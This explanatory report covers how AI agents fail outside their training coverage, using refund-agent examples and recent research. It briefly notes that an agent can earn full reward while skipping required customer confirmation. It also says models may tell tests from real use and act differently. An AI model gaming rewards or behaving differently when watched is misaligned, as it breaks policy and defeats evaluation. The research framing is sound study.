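# How AI agents fail on cases their training and prompts did not cover

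## What does it mean for a case to be outside an agent's coverage?

An AI agent is a language model with tools and instructions that it uses to take a series of actions toward a goal. Companies use agents to write software, do research, operate computers and talk to customers. The code around the model, called a harness, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks. Builders train and instruct an agent for the situations they can foresee, but in use it also meets situations they did not foresee. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as generalisation and distribution shift. The problem is harder for agents than for programs that only label or predict, because an agent acts on its mistakes and then has to continue from the resulting situation.

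*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop, where they handle requests such as refunds. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a written policy, and fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. In each of the 115 tasks, a second language model plays the customer. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once, and cannot exchange an item for a different type of product. The software enforces some restrictions. For example, it returns an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other restrictions appear only in the written policy, and the agent has to apply them.

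An agent's coverage is the range of situations whose kind appears somewhere in its preparation. For the refund agent, four things set it:

- the training data, meaning the text and practice tasks from which the model learned;
- the written rules, here the refund policy;
- the examples in the prompt, perhaps three or four model conversations;
- the development cases, which are the test tickets that the builders run again and again while they adjust everything else.

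The last group is often small. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. In one of its sample tests, the agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. It passes if, among other things, it verifies the customer's identity, refunds no more than 100, sends a confirmation and finishes within ten turns.

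A case is uncovered if its kind does not appear in the practice tasks, the policy, the examples or the development cases, and covered if it appears in at least one of them. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days, and a customer writes on day 45 about a kettle that its manufacturer recalled that morning. If recalls appear in none of those four places, the builders have no grounds for predicting what the agent will do.

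The web text from which the model first learned surely does mention recalls, though, which makes it hard to say where coverage ends. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), training on such broad text has blurred the boundary between what is inside and outside a model's training distribution. Researchers who want a clear boundary have to build one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories without typing errors, then added typing errors to the test stories, so the researchers knew the model had essentially never seen one. Nobody can do the same for a commercial model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a workable view in which broad training widens coverage, but the task rule, the tool interface or the policy can still change. The refund model has read about recalls, but it has never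 seen how this shop wants to handle one with these tools.

### How training sets coverage

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on example answers or action sequences and learns to imitate them. For the refund agent, these might be transcripts in which a skilled clerk looks up the order, checks the date, asks the customer to confirm and issues the refund. At each step, training raises the probability the model assigns to the clerk's next action, given the transcript so far. The model does not practise anything the transcripts leave out. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose OpenAgent study measures agents under changed conditions, point out that standard fine-tuning uses only successful runs. A model can therefore finish its training without a single example of a broken tool.

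In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn reward. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, describe a common version in which the model attempts the same task several times and each complete attempt receives a score R. Every action in an attempt then gets the weight

(R − mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

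Suppose the agent tries one ticket eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so actions in the successful attempts get a weight of about +1.7 and actions in the failed ones about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that ticket. This is one reason to do some supervised fine-tuning first. Liu and colleagues found that their model's score stayed near zero in a simulated science laboratory even after long reinforcement learning, so they had to start it off with expert demonstrations.

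The reward also limits what the agent learns. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 when the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn this reward even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm. An agent trained on this score would have practised thousands of returns without being penalised for failing to ask.

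### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix met in use. Write x for a ticket and y for the right response to it. The probability of meeting the pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

that is, how common the ticket is, times how likely that response is to be the right one for it. Either factor can change.

When only P(x) changes, the agent faces a new mix of known cases. This is usually called covariate shift, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the narrower term "sub-population shift" for changes in the shares of known groups. Accuracy can fall even though every ticket is of a known kind. For example, the refund agent might get 95% of ordinary returns right but only 70% of gift returns. Its overall accuracy would then fall from about 94% to 85% if gift returns rose from 5% of tickets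 to 40% in January.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same ticket now has a different right answer. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change of loan policy as a common example. In the shop, this could happen when the return window is cut from 30 days to 14. A return request on day 20 reads the same as it did last month, so a monitor that checks only incoming tickets won't detect the change. Updating the written policy makes the rules cover the case again, but the old transcripts and prompt examples still bias the agent toward the old answer until someone replaces them.

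Other cases, such as the recalled kettle, have no counterpart in training. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) treats these separately because the standard definitions of shift do not explicitly include inputs that belong to no known class. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), however, applies "concept shift" to the appearance of new classes, so two papers can report on concept shift and mean different things.

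Cases outside an agent's coverage also differ in how far outside they are, and in which direction. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates this with a map of forks on which the training data is land. If a network has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, surrounded by land. A fork with six is in a bay, because its material and shape are familiar but it has more tines than any fork in the training data. A two-tined wooden fork, lit strangely and seen from a new angle, is out at sea. Similarly, a refund agent that has trained on orders of two and six items will probably manage an order of four, but an order of sixty items in three currencies is much further outside its coverage.

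### Shifts that come with tools

An agent reads tool descriptions, calls the tools and reads the results, and each of these can differ from training. Lv and colleagues distinguish four places where these differences can occur.

| What changes | How it might look to the refund agent |
|---|---|
| User requests | The customer buries the request in a long complaint, or omits the order number |
| Available tools | The refund tool has a new name, or keeps its name and works differently, or now needs another tool to run before it |
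| Tool outputs | The order lookup returns nothing, an error, or a notice that the order has a new number |
| Whole domain | The company moves the agent to clinic bookings, where requests, tools and outputs all differ but the agent still has to search, select and confirm |

The errors these changes cause affect the rest of a run. An agent that misreads an empty lookup as "no such order" carries that error in its history, and every later decision depends on it, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. The boundaries between the rows are partly a matter of choice. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) counts a reworded tool description as a change in what the agent reads, while Lv and colleagues count renamed tools as a change in the tools themselves, so their results on "tool changes" are not directly comparable.

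*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes another distinction, between a change of goal and a change in how the environment behaves. A shop that starts to prefer store credit over cash has changed the agent's goal. If refunds that used to post immediately now take two days, the environment has changed, and an agent that checks the balance straight away may refund the customer twice.

The agent can also cause a shift itself. If customers discover that the word "defective" speeds up a refund, they will use it more, and new tickets will become less like the ones in the log. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists this feedback between a model and its users as an open problem.

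### New tasks, new environments and the generalisation gap

A held-out case is a test case that neither the agent nor its builders see until the evaluation. A held-out case can still be covered. A builder could train the refund agent on 80 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and hold out the other 35, but those 35 would be new tasks in a familiar environment, because they use the same tools, database and policy. τ-bench also has 50 tasks set in a simulated airline, which has its own tools and a more complicated policy. That environment would be unfamiliar to an agent trained only on the retail tasks.

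Many claims about generalisation depend on this difference. Liu and colleagues observe that much of the reported evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from new tasks in a familiar environment. Older work on games also tested agents this way. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard test in which an agent practises on 200 levels of a video game and then plays levels from the full range that the same generator can produce. A good score on this test is little evidence that the agent could play a different game. Held-out cases can also be more demanding within the same environment. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out cases with requirements that the visible examples omit.

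The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = score on development cases − score on held-out cases.

An agent that scores 95% on its development tickets and 80% on held-out ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. A rival that scores 70% and 68% has a gap of only 2, but the first agent is still better on the held-out tickets. Kirk and colleagues say a builder might reasonably choose the rival for a new setting, because its performance there is less likely to differ from its test results, but they recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test score. An agent that acts at random will typically have a gap of zero. The gap can also shrink simply because the held-out cases are easier. And if the held-out cases are of the same kinds as the development cases, a small gap does not show how the agent will handle kinds that neither set contains.

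### Estimating how much is uncovered

Builders cannot list the kinds of case they have failed to think of. They can estimate how often such cases will arrive, using a method that Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, worked out for samples of animals, with credit to Alan Turing for the central formula. Sort a log of N tickets into types and count the types that occur exactly once, n₁. Then

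chance that the next ticket is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ ÷ N.

The types seen once matter because they let us measure how often a ticket's type appears nowhere else in the log. If we set one ticket aside, its type is missing from the rest only if that ticket was the only one of its type. If we do this for every ticket in turn, the share whose type is missing from the rest is n₁ ÷ N.

Suppose the shop has logged 500 tickets, and 40 types appear once. The estimate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%, so about 800 of the next 10,000 tickets will be of types absent from the log. There may be far fewer than 800 such types, since one might account for hundreds of tickets. The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at no more than 0.6179 ÷ N, which for 500 tickets means a typical error of up to about 3.5 percentage points, or 350 of the next 10,000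 tickets. The estimate also depends on how the builder sorts the tickets. Dividing "damaged item" into twenty finer types will produce more types that occur once, and so a higher estimate.

Software testers use the formula to decide when to stop. In one example from *STADS* (2018), a program fed generated inputs to a piece of software. After twelve hours, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour was 7 in a million. After a full day it was 0.8 in a million, and the tester could judge whether the remaining risk justified more computing time. A shop could likewise keep adding to its ticket log until the estimated chance of a new type is low enough to let the agent issue refunds unsupervised. Somebody would still have to write rules or tests for the types that turn up, because logging a type does not cover it.

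The estimate assumes that the tickets are a random sample from a population that doesn't change. Anthropic recommends building early test sets from past failures, but such a set isn't a random sample of tickets, so the count has to come from the ordinary log. If the shop starts selling in another country or adds medical devices to its catalogue, the 8% no longer applies, because it was based on tickets from before the change. A new return window changes the right answers but not the types of ticket, so it doesn't affect the estimate. Checking each week's tickets against the original log would reveal the effect of selling in a new country, because the share of unseen types would rise well above 8%. Somebody has to check the agent's answers against the current policy to catch errors caused by the new return window.

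## Why can a rule that fits every covered case fail on a new one?

A set of covered cases almost always fits more than one rule. The agent learns one of them in training, and nothing in the data shows which one the builders meant. Suppose the refund agent trains on 1,000 tickets in which every damaged item came with a photo and no undamaged item did. "Approve if the item is damaged" gets all 1,000 right, and so does "approve if the ticket has a photo". Then 100 new tickets arrive: 40 damaged items with a photo, 20 damaged items without one, 10 undamaged items with a photo, and 30 undamaged items without one. The damage rule gets all 100 right, but the photo rule gets only 70 right, because it denies refunds for the 20 damaged items without a photo and approves them for the 10 undamaged items with one.

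Two more rules also fit the training tickets perfectly.

| Rule | Training tickets right, of 1,000 | New tickets right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if damaged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Approve if damaged or with a photo | 1,000 | 90 |
| Approve if damaged and with a photo | 1,000 | 80 |
| Approve if with a photo | 1,000 | 70 |

A ticket may or may not involve damage, and may or may not have photos, so there are four kinds of ticket. Training fixed the answer for two of them. Each of the other two could have either answer, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the training data. Each further kind that training leaves out doubles the number of rules. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of ticket, and a training set that covered 1,000 of them would still leave 2²⁴, or about 17 million, rules that fit it perfectly. Ten thousand more tickets of the two original kinds would not eliminate any of the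 four rules in the table, and testing on a random held-out sample of the same log would not separate them either.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. The models performed about equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of particular behaviours. These differences suggest that the new conditions were not simply harder, since that should have made all the models worse together.

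The same work separates these ties from cases where the wrong rule scores better in training. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the image lacked, so a model that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on the training data. To fix that, a builder has to remove the ink or accept a lower score, because choosing among models with equal scores won't help.

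### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that gets covered cases right by using a feature that accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is the standard reference. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews several examples from image recognition, including networks that rely on background or texture and so label the same object differently when its surroundings change. Researchers responded partly by collecting data from several environments and looking for features whose link to the right answer stays the same in all of them.

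Training probably favours the photo rule because it is simpler. Whether a ticket has a photo is a single field, whereas judging damage means reading the customer's account. Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the rule and a list of its exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the photo rule takes 20 bits to write down and the damage rule takes 200. With no exceptions, the photo rule is 180 bits shorter. Identifying one exception among 1,000 tickets takes about 10 bits, so the damage rule gives the shorter total only once the log contains at least 19 tickets that break the photo rule. Neural networks do not literally count bits, but the example shows how a shortcut could survive a few counterexamples.

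In *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, Yang, Li and colleagues use this view of learning to analyse models that write out long chains of reasoning. If a number from the middle of a calculation stays visible in the text and happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy that number instead of solving the problem. They prove that when such a shortcut is shorter than the intended rule, the learner's answers must depend on text that should make no difference.

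They compared this kind of model with a recursive one, which starts a fresh text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. On new problems of the familiar kind, the ordinary model caught up with the recursive one. On longer or more deeply nested problems, its accuracy fell sharply, and in experiments with planted shortcuts, its answers often followed them. The recursive model did much better because its input didn't include the misleading text. An agent's input usually includes its whole history, with old tool results and abandoned plans, any of which could contain such a shortcut. Hiding the history helps only when a subproblem can be solved from its own description.

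### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also follow the wrong rule skillfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin scores points. In training, it was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the far right, usually ignoring the coin.

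In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but scores poorly because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward. This can occur only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills and another goal matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. The reward in CoinRun was correct, whereas the reward in τ-bench is faulty because an agent can earn full reward for processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

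In another game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A different agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one made sense. When keys became plentiful, the agent still collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the spare ones.

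In CoinRun, adding a few counterexamples by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over a fairly large region before the agent stopped using the goal's location as a guide.

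*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare counterexamples can fail to correct a wrong rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score. If the coin lies somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses 10 points there, which is an average of 0.01 points per level. Training therefore does little to correct this behaviour. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst regret, which is the largest gap on any level between the best possible score and the agent's own. The unusual level then counts for the full 10 points. In theory, an idealised version of this training prevents the failure, and in experiments, real versions reduced it but did not eliminate it. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let the agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward, and reported that it generalised to the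 right goal.

These agents played simple games, and the evidence on language-model agents is thinner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward an answer for looking correct, and that over a long run a small error in the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. One remedy is to score each step as well as the result. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step by itself. It doesn't show that the remedy would catch an agent whose steps all look reasonable but whose overall aim is wrong.

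### A limit on the error after a shift

Ideally, a builder could calculate how badly an agent might do in a new setting before sending it there. The best-known attempt is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as approving or refusing a refund. Call the training setting the source and the new one the target. For every rule h in a class of rules H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

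target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ m] + λ.

- The source and target errors are the shares of tickets that the rule gets wrong in each setting.
- The divergence, d, measures how differently the settings look to rules in H. Take two rules and find how often they disagree in the source and how often in the target. Twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, is d, which can range from 0 to 2.
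- The square-root term allows for error in estimating d from m unlabelled tickets from each setting. The number v, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way.
- The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, source plus target, of any single rule in H.

Here H is the set of four rules in the table. The damage rule and the photo rule agree on every training ticket but disagree on 30% of the new ones. No other pair's disagreement rate changes more between the two sets, so ½d is 0.3. The damage rule makes no errors on either set, so λ is 0. Ignoring sampling error, the theorem guarantees that any rule in H will get at most 30% of the new tickets wrong. The photo rule gets exactly 30% wrong, and the damage rule gets none wrong. The guarantee is the same for both because the only term on the right that depends on the chosen rule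 is its source error, which is zero for all four.

Sampling error raises the limit on the error much further. The VC dimension v is 2 for these four rules. With 1,000 tickets from each setting and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.74, so the limit rises to 104%, which rules out nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 83,000 tickets from each setting. Large neural networks can represent far more rules, and for a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the same reduction would take about 100 trillion tickets from each setting.

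The divergence is also hard to calculate exactly, and it can be large for reasons that have nothing to do with refunds. Suppose the shop redesigns its form, and any model can now tell an old ticket from a new one. For a rich enough class of rules, ½d then reaches 1, and the guarantee again allows any error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe such bounds as often intractable and usually vacuous in real settings. *ODD* (2025) concludes that the divergence is usually too hard to estimate for researchers to use the theory to predict performance directly.

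Measuring λ, the lowest total error a single rule can reach across the two settings, requires correct answers from the target setting, which the builder lacks. λ matters most when the right answers change. Suppose the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, and a fifth of tickets in both periods concern returns made between those limits. Any fixed rule gets those tickets wrong in one period or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that making two settings look alike cannot supply answers that the source data never contained.

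Rosenfeld and Garg get more useful numbers by asking a narrower question. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target data. The original's source error plus the extra disagreement on the target data, with an allowance for sampling, gives an upper limit on its target error. This assumes that the true answers differ from the original model's by no more than the critic's do. On a range of image datasets, the limit held almost every time, even where accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. They stress that no method can give such a limit under a shift without some assumption. Their method also needs examples from the new setting, which a shop doesn't have for a recall that hasn't happened yet.

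### What a robust agent must know about causes

An agent that understood why damaged items come with photos would be less likely to confuse having a photo with being damaged. It would know, for example, that a missing photo isn't evidence of an undamaged item when the upload button is broken. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough changes of this sort must have learned such causal relations, however its builders trained it.

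They measure how well an agent copes by its regret, which is the value the best possible policy would achieve minus the value the agent achieves. They consider local interventions, each of which alters one variable without reference to the others, such as setting "photo" to "no" on every ticket, and random mixtures of these interventions. If an agent has zero regret under all of them, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the outcome, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small but above zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well under such changes.

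The proof infers what it needs from the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose approving a refund is worth +1 if the item is damaged and −1 if it isn't, refusing is worth 0, and the agent has to decide without seeing the ticket. An unknown share p of items is damaged. Now replace a randomly chosen share q of items with damaged ones. The share of damaged items becomes q + (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent switches from refusing to approving when this passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.3, then 0.3 + 0.7p = 0.5, so the damage rate p must be about 29%. By repeating this with other variables and mixtures, Richens and Everitt recover the whole model.

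The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment, and it must be told which change has occurred. At least some of these changes must alter the best policy. The theorem can also fail in a few finely balanced environments. Most importantly for this report, it assumes that the decision does not affect the part of the world that determines its value. This holds for a doctor who sorts patients by risk, but not for an agent that changes a database and then has to deal with the result. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to tasks like the agent's, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up on such tasks.

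The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fits two causal explanations equally well, the agent cannot learn from it which is right. The 1,000 refund tickets have this problem, because none of them has damage without photos or photos without damage. An agent could handle every ticket in that log correctly without knowing whether damage or photos matter. The theorem would not apply to that agent, because the agent has not shown that it can handle even one change.

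### Three experiments from 2026

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer easy multiple-choice questions as one of two characters with opposite rules. Each question followed a tag, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

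Next they applied reinforcement learning using only questions with tag A, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under tag A, close to the original model's 65%, and fell from 40% to zero under tag B. The questions under the two tags were identical, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Training on tag B had the opposite effect.

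A simple calculation explains the result. Suppose the characters stay fixed and training adjusts only a preference score for each, which determines how often it appears. The score then changes at the rate

share of responses × (the character's average reward − the overall average reward).

If Alice gets 60% of tag-A questions right, Bob gets none, and each supplies half the responses, the average is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate, and neither rate depends on tag B.

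The same formula shows what happens when two rules earn the same reward. Suppose the refund model starts by following the photo rule on 40% of attempts, the damage rule on 20%, and rules that earn nothing on the rest. The photo and damage rules each earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.6. The photo rule's score then rises at 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16, and the damage rule's at 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. The photo rule gains faster because the model already followed it more often. Habits from pretraining could give a rule this kind of head start.

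Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also found it when they replaced the tags with two different question sets. In another version, which used years as tags, training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A builder who kept retraining such a model on recent cases would still have a model that failed on the next year's cases.

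In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps and write each one as a series of compass directions. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps where they had never practised the task, but did much worse on paths longer than any they had practised, even on the map used for practice.

Longer paths give the model more chances to make a mistake, so the researchers checked whether that explained the drop. They split each long path into two halves of a familiar length and tested the model on each half separately.

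| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path right | 77% | 53% |
| Both halves right when tested separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole path right, given that both halves were | 81% | 59% |

The models could still solve most of the halves, but they increasingly failed to join them in one long answer. Reinforcement learning did not beat the best score from supervised fine-tuning, and choosing the shortest of ten attempts improved results but did not stop the decline. Adding a few slightly longer examples, about 1% of the training data, raised success on paths of 30 steps to nearly 90%. Adding far more shorter examples helped little, and adding paths of 80 steps made results worse.

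The models succeeded on new maps, but they had already learned which points on those maps were connected. Before learning the task, they had trained on random walks over all the maps, including the test maps. These walks were also longer than the practice paths, so the length of the text alone does not explain the failure.

A case can be far from a model's training data and still be easy by ordinary standards. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model on solutions to a million random 15-puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards but failed on a board one move from completion, which a young child could finish. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the training set probably contained none.

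### From constructed cases to ordinary training

The Alice and Bob experiment shows that successful training can make a model worse on the same questions in a different setting, but not how often this happens. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately planted both characters and gave them names that the model had to state. They do not expect natural failures to look much like this, and they found it hard to make the experiment more realistic in several ways at once. In ordinary training, rules that depend on the setting would have to develop on their own.

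The essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* points out that companies mix many different objectives when they train a model, and argues that conditional policies are one possible result. A model would also need a cue that works like the tag. Barzdukas and colleagues note that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that difference could serve as the cue. The mechanism is therefore plausible in commercial models, but neither work measures how much of their behaviour it explains.

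The evidence for underspecification is less artificial, because D'Amour and colleagues found it in production-grade systems by retraining the same model with a different random seed. Those systems were mostly classifiers and predictors, and they predate today's agents. Tong and colleagues tested part of their result on an existing language model with 7 billion parameters, using about 1,000 training examples on one type of mathematics problem. Choosing questions that needed many different combinations of operations raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, while using fewer questions with ten solutions each raised it only to 72%. This supports their finding that varied questions matter more than varied solutions. They did not test longer problems in the same way, and their path-finding models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, which current agents normally use.

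Ordinary data is also messier than the data in most of these experiments. Some customers with broken kettles will forget to attach a photo, and those tickets are evidence against the photo rule. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to make a large difference, but the maze agent needed far more, so no single percentage is enough in every case. A builder who suspects the photo rule can count the tickets that have damage but no photo, or a photo but no damage, and add more if there are too few. But ten features make 45 pairs to check, and the feature that causes trouble may be one that nobody recorded.

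## How well does training in some environments carry over to others?

Developers can rarely train an agent in every environment where it will work. The refund agent might train in one simulated shop and then work for a different shop, or at a clinic's booking desk. To measure how much of the training carries over, researchers train a model in one environment, test it in others, and compare its scores with those from before training.

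Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, which have 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). They applied reinforcement learning in five text environments:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a request;
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
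- TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, where it does household tasks in simulated rooms;
- BabyAI, a simple grid world.

Scores run from 0 to 100 and average eight attempts at each task.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Training carried over well within a single environment. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard groups based on how well the original 7B model did on them, then trained on one group at a time. The table shows the 7B model's scores on hard tasks.

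| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced over 90% of the gain that training on hard tasks did. The share was about three-quarters in TextCraft and just under two-thirds in SearchQA. Easy and hard tasks use the same commands and the same kinds of page or room, so the agent was probably learning how the environment works.

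Tong and colleagues found much weaker transfer to paths longer than any in training, but their models had to write out a whole path without feedback. An agent in WebShop sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. The hard tasks were also those on which the original model did badly, and they may not have been longer than anything in training.

Xi and colleagues also tried training on easy tasks first, then hard ones. This raised the 7B model's score on hard TextCraft tasks to 64.0. They report that this order usually worked best, but it gave the highest overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

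### From one environment to another

Training in WebShop raised the 3B model's score there by 72.6 points, but raised its average score in the other four environments by only 6.3. Averaged across all five training environments, the 3B model gained about 51 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.3 in the others. The 7B model gained about 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others.

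| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

After training, 15 of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 5 fell. The largest rise, 18.5 points, was in WebShop after training in SearchQA. Good searching helps in both environments. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained model searched for the key details. Transfer to ALFWorld was harder because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which doesn't help an agent find the right commands.

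The largest drop was in WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Unlike the other four environments, BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same agent improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also have no list. BabyAI training also raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

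The agents also made different kinds of mistakes depending on where they had trained. Xi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, classify the failed runs. In WebShop, agents trained there lost track of the situation or of earlier steps in 4.3% of failed runs, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

### Training in several environments

If a builder knows which environments an agent will work in, they can train it in all of them. Xi and colleagues tried this in two ways. In sequential training, the agent finishes one environment before starting the next. In mixed training, it gets tasks from all the environments in random order.

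Training in two environments in sequence caused little forgetting. A 7B agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, against 80.9 for one trained only there, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, though the agent could lose more of its skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way.

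In an environment that neither training stage covers, the second stage can undo gains from the first. Training in TextCraft raised the 7B model's WebShop score to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI makes a better first stage because it gives more feedback.

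### Which environments make good training

A builder who doesn't know where the agent will work needs another way to choose its training. Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that predict how well an agent trained there will do elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (the simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

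The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little skill there to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models, one trained briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other with supervised fine-tuning on transcripts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

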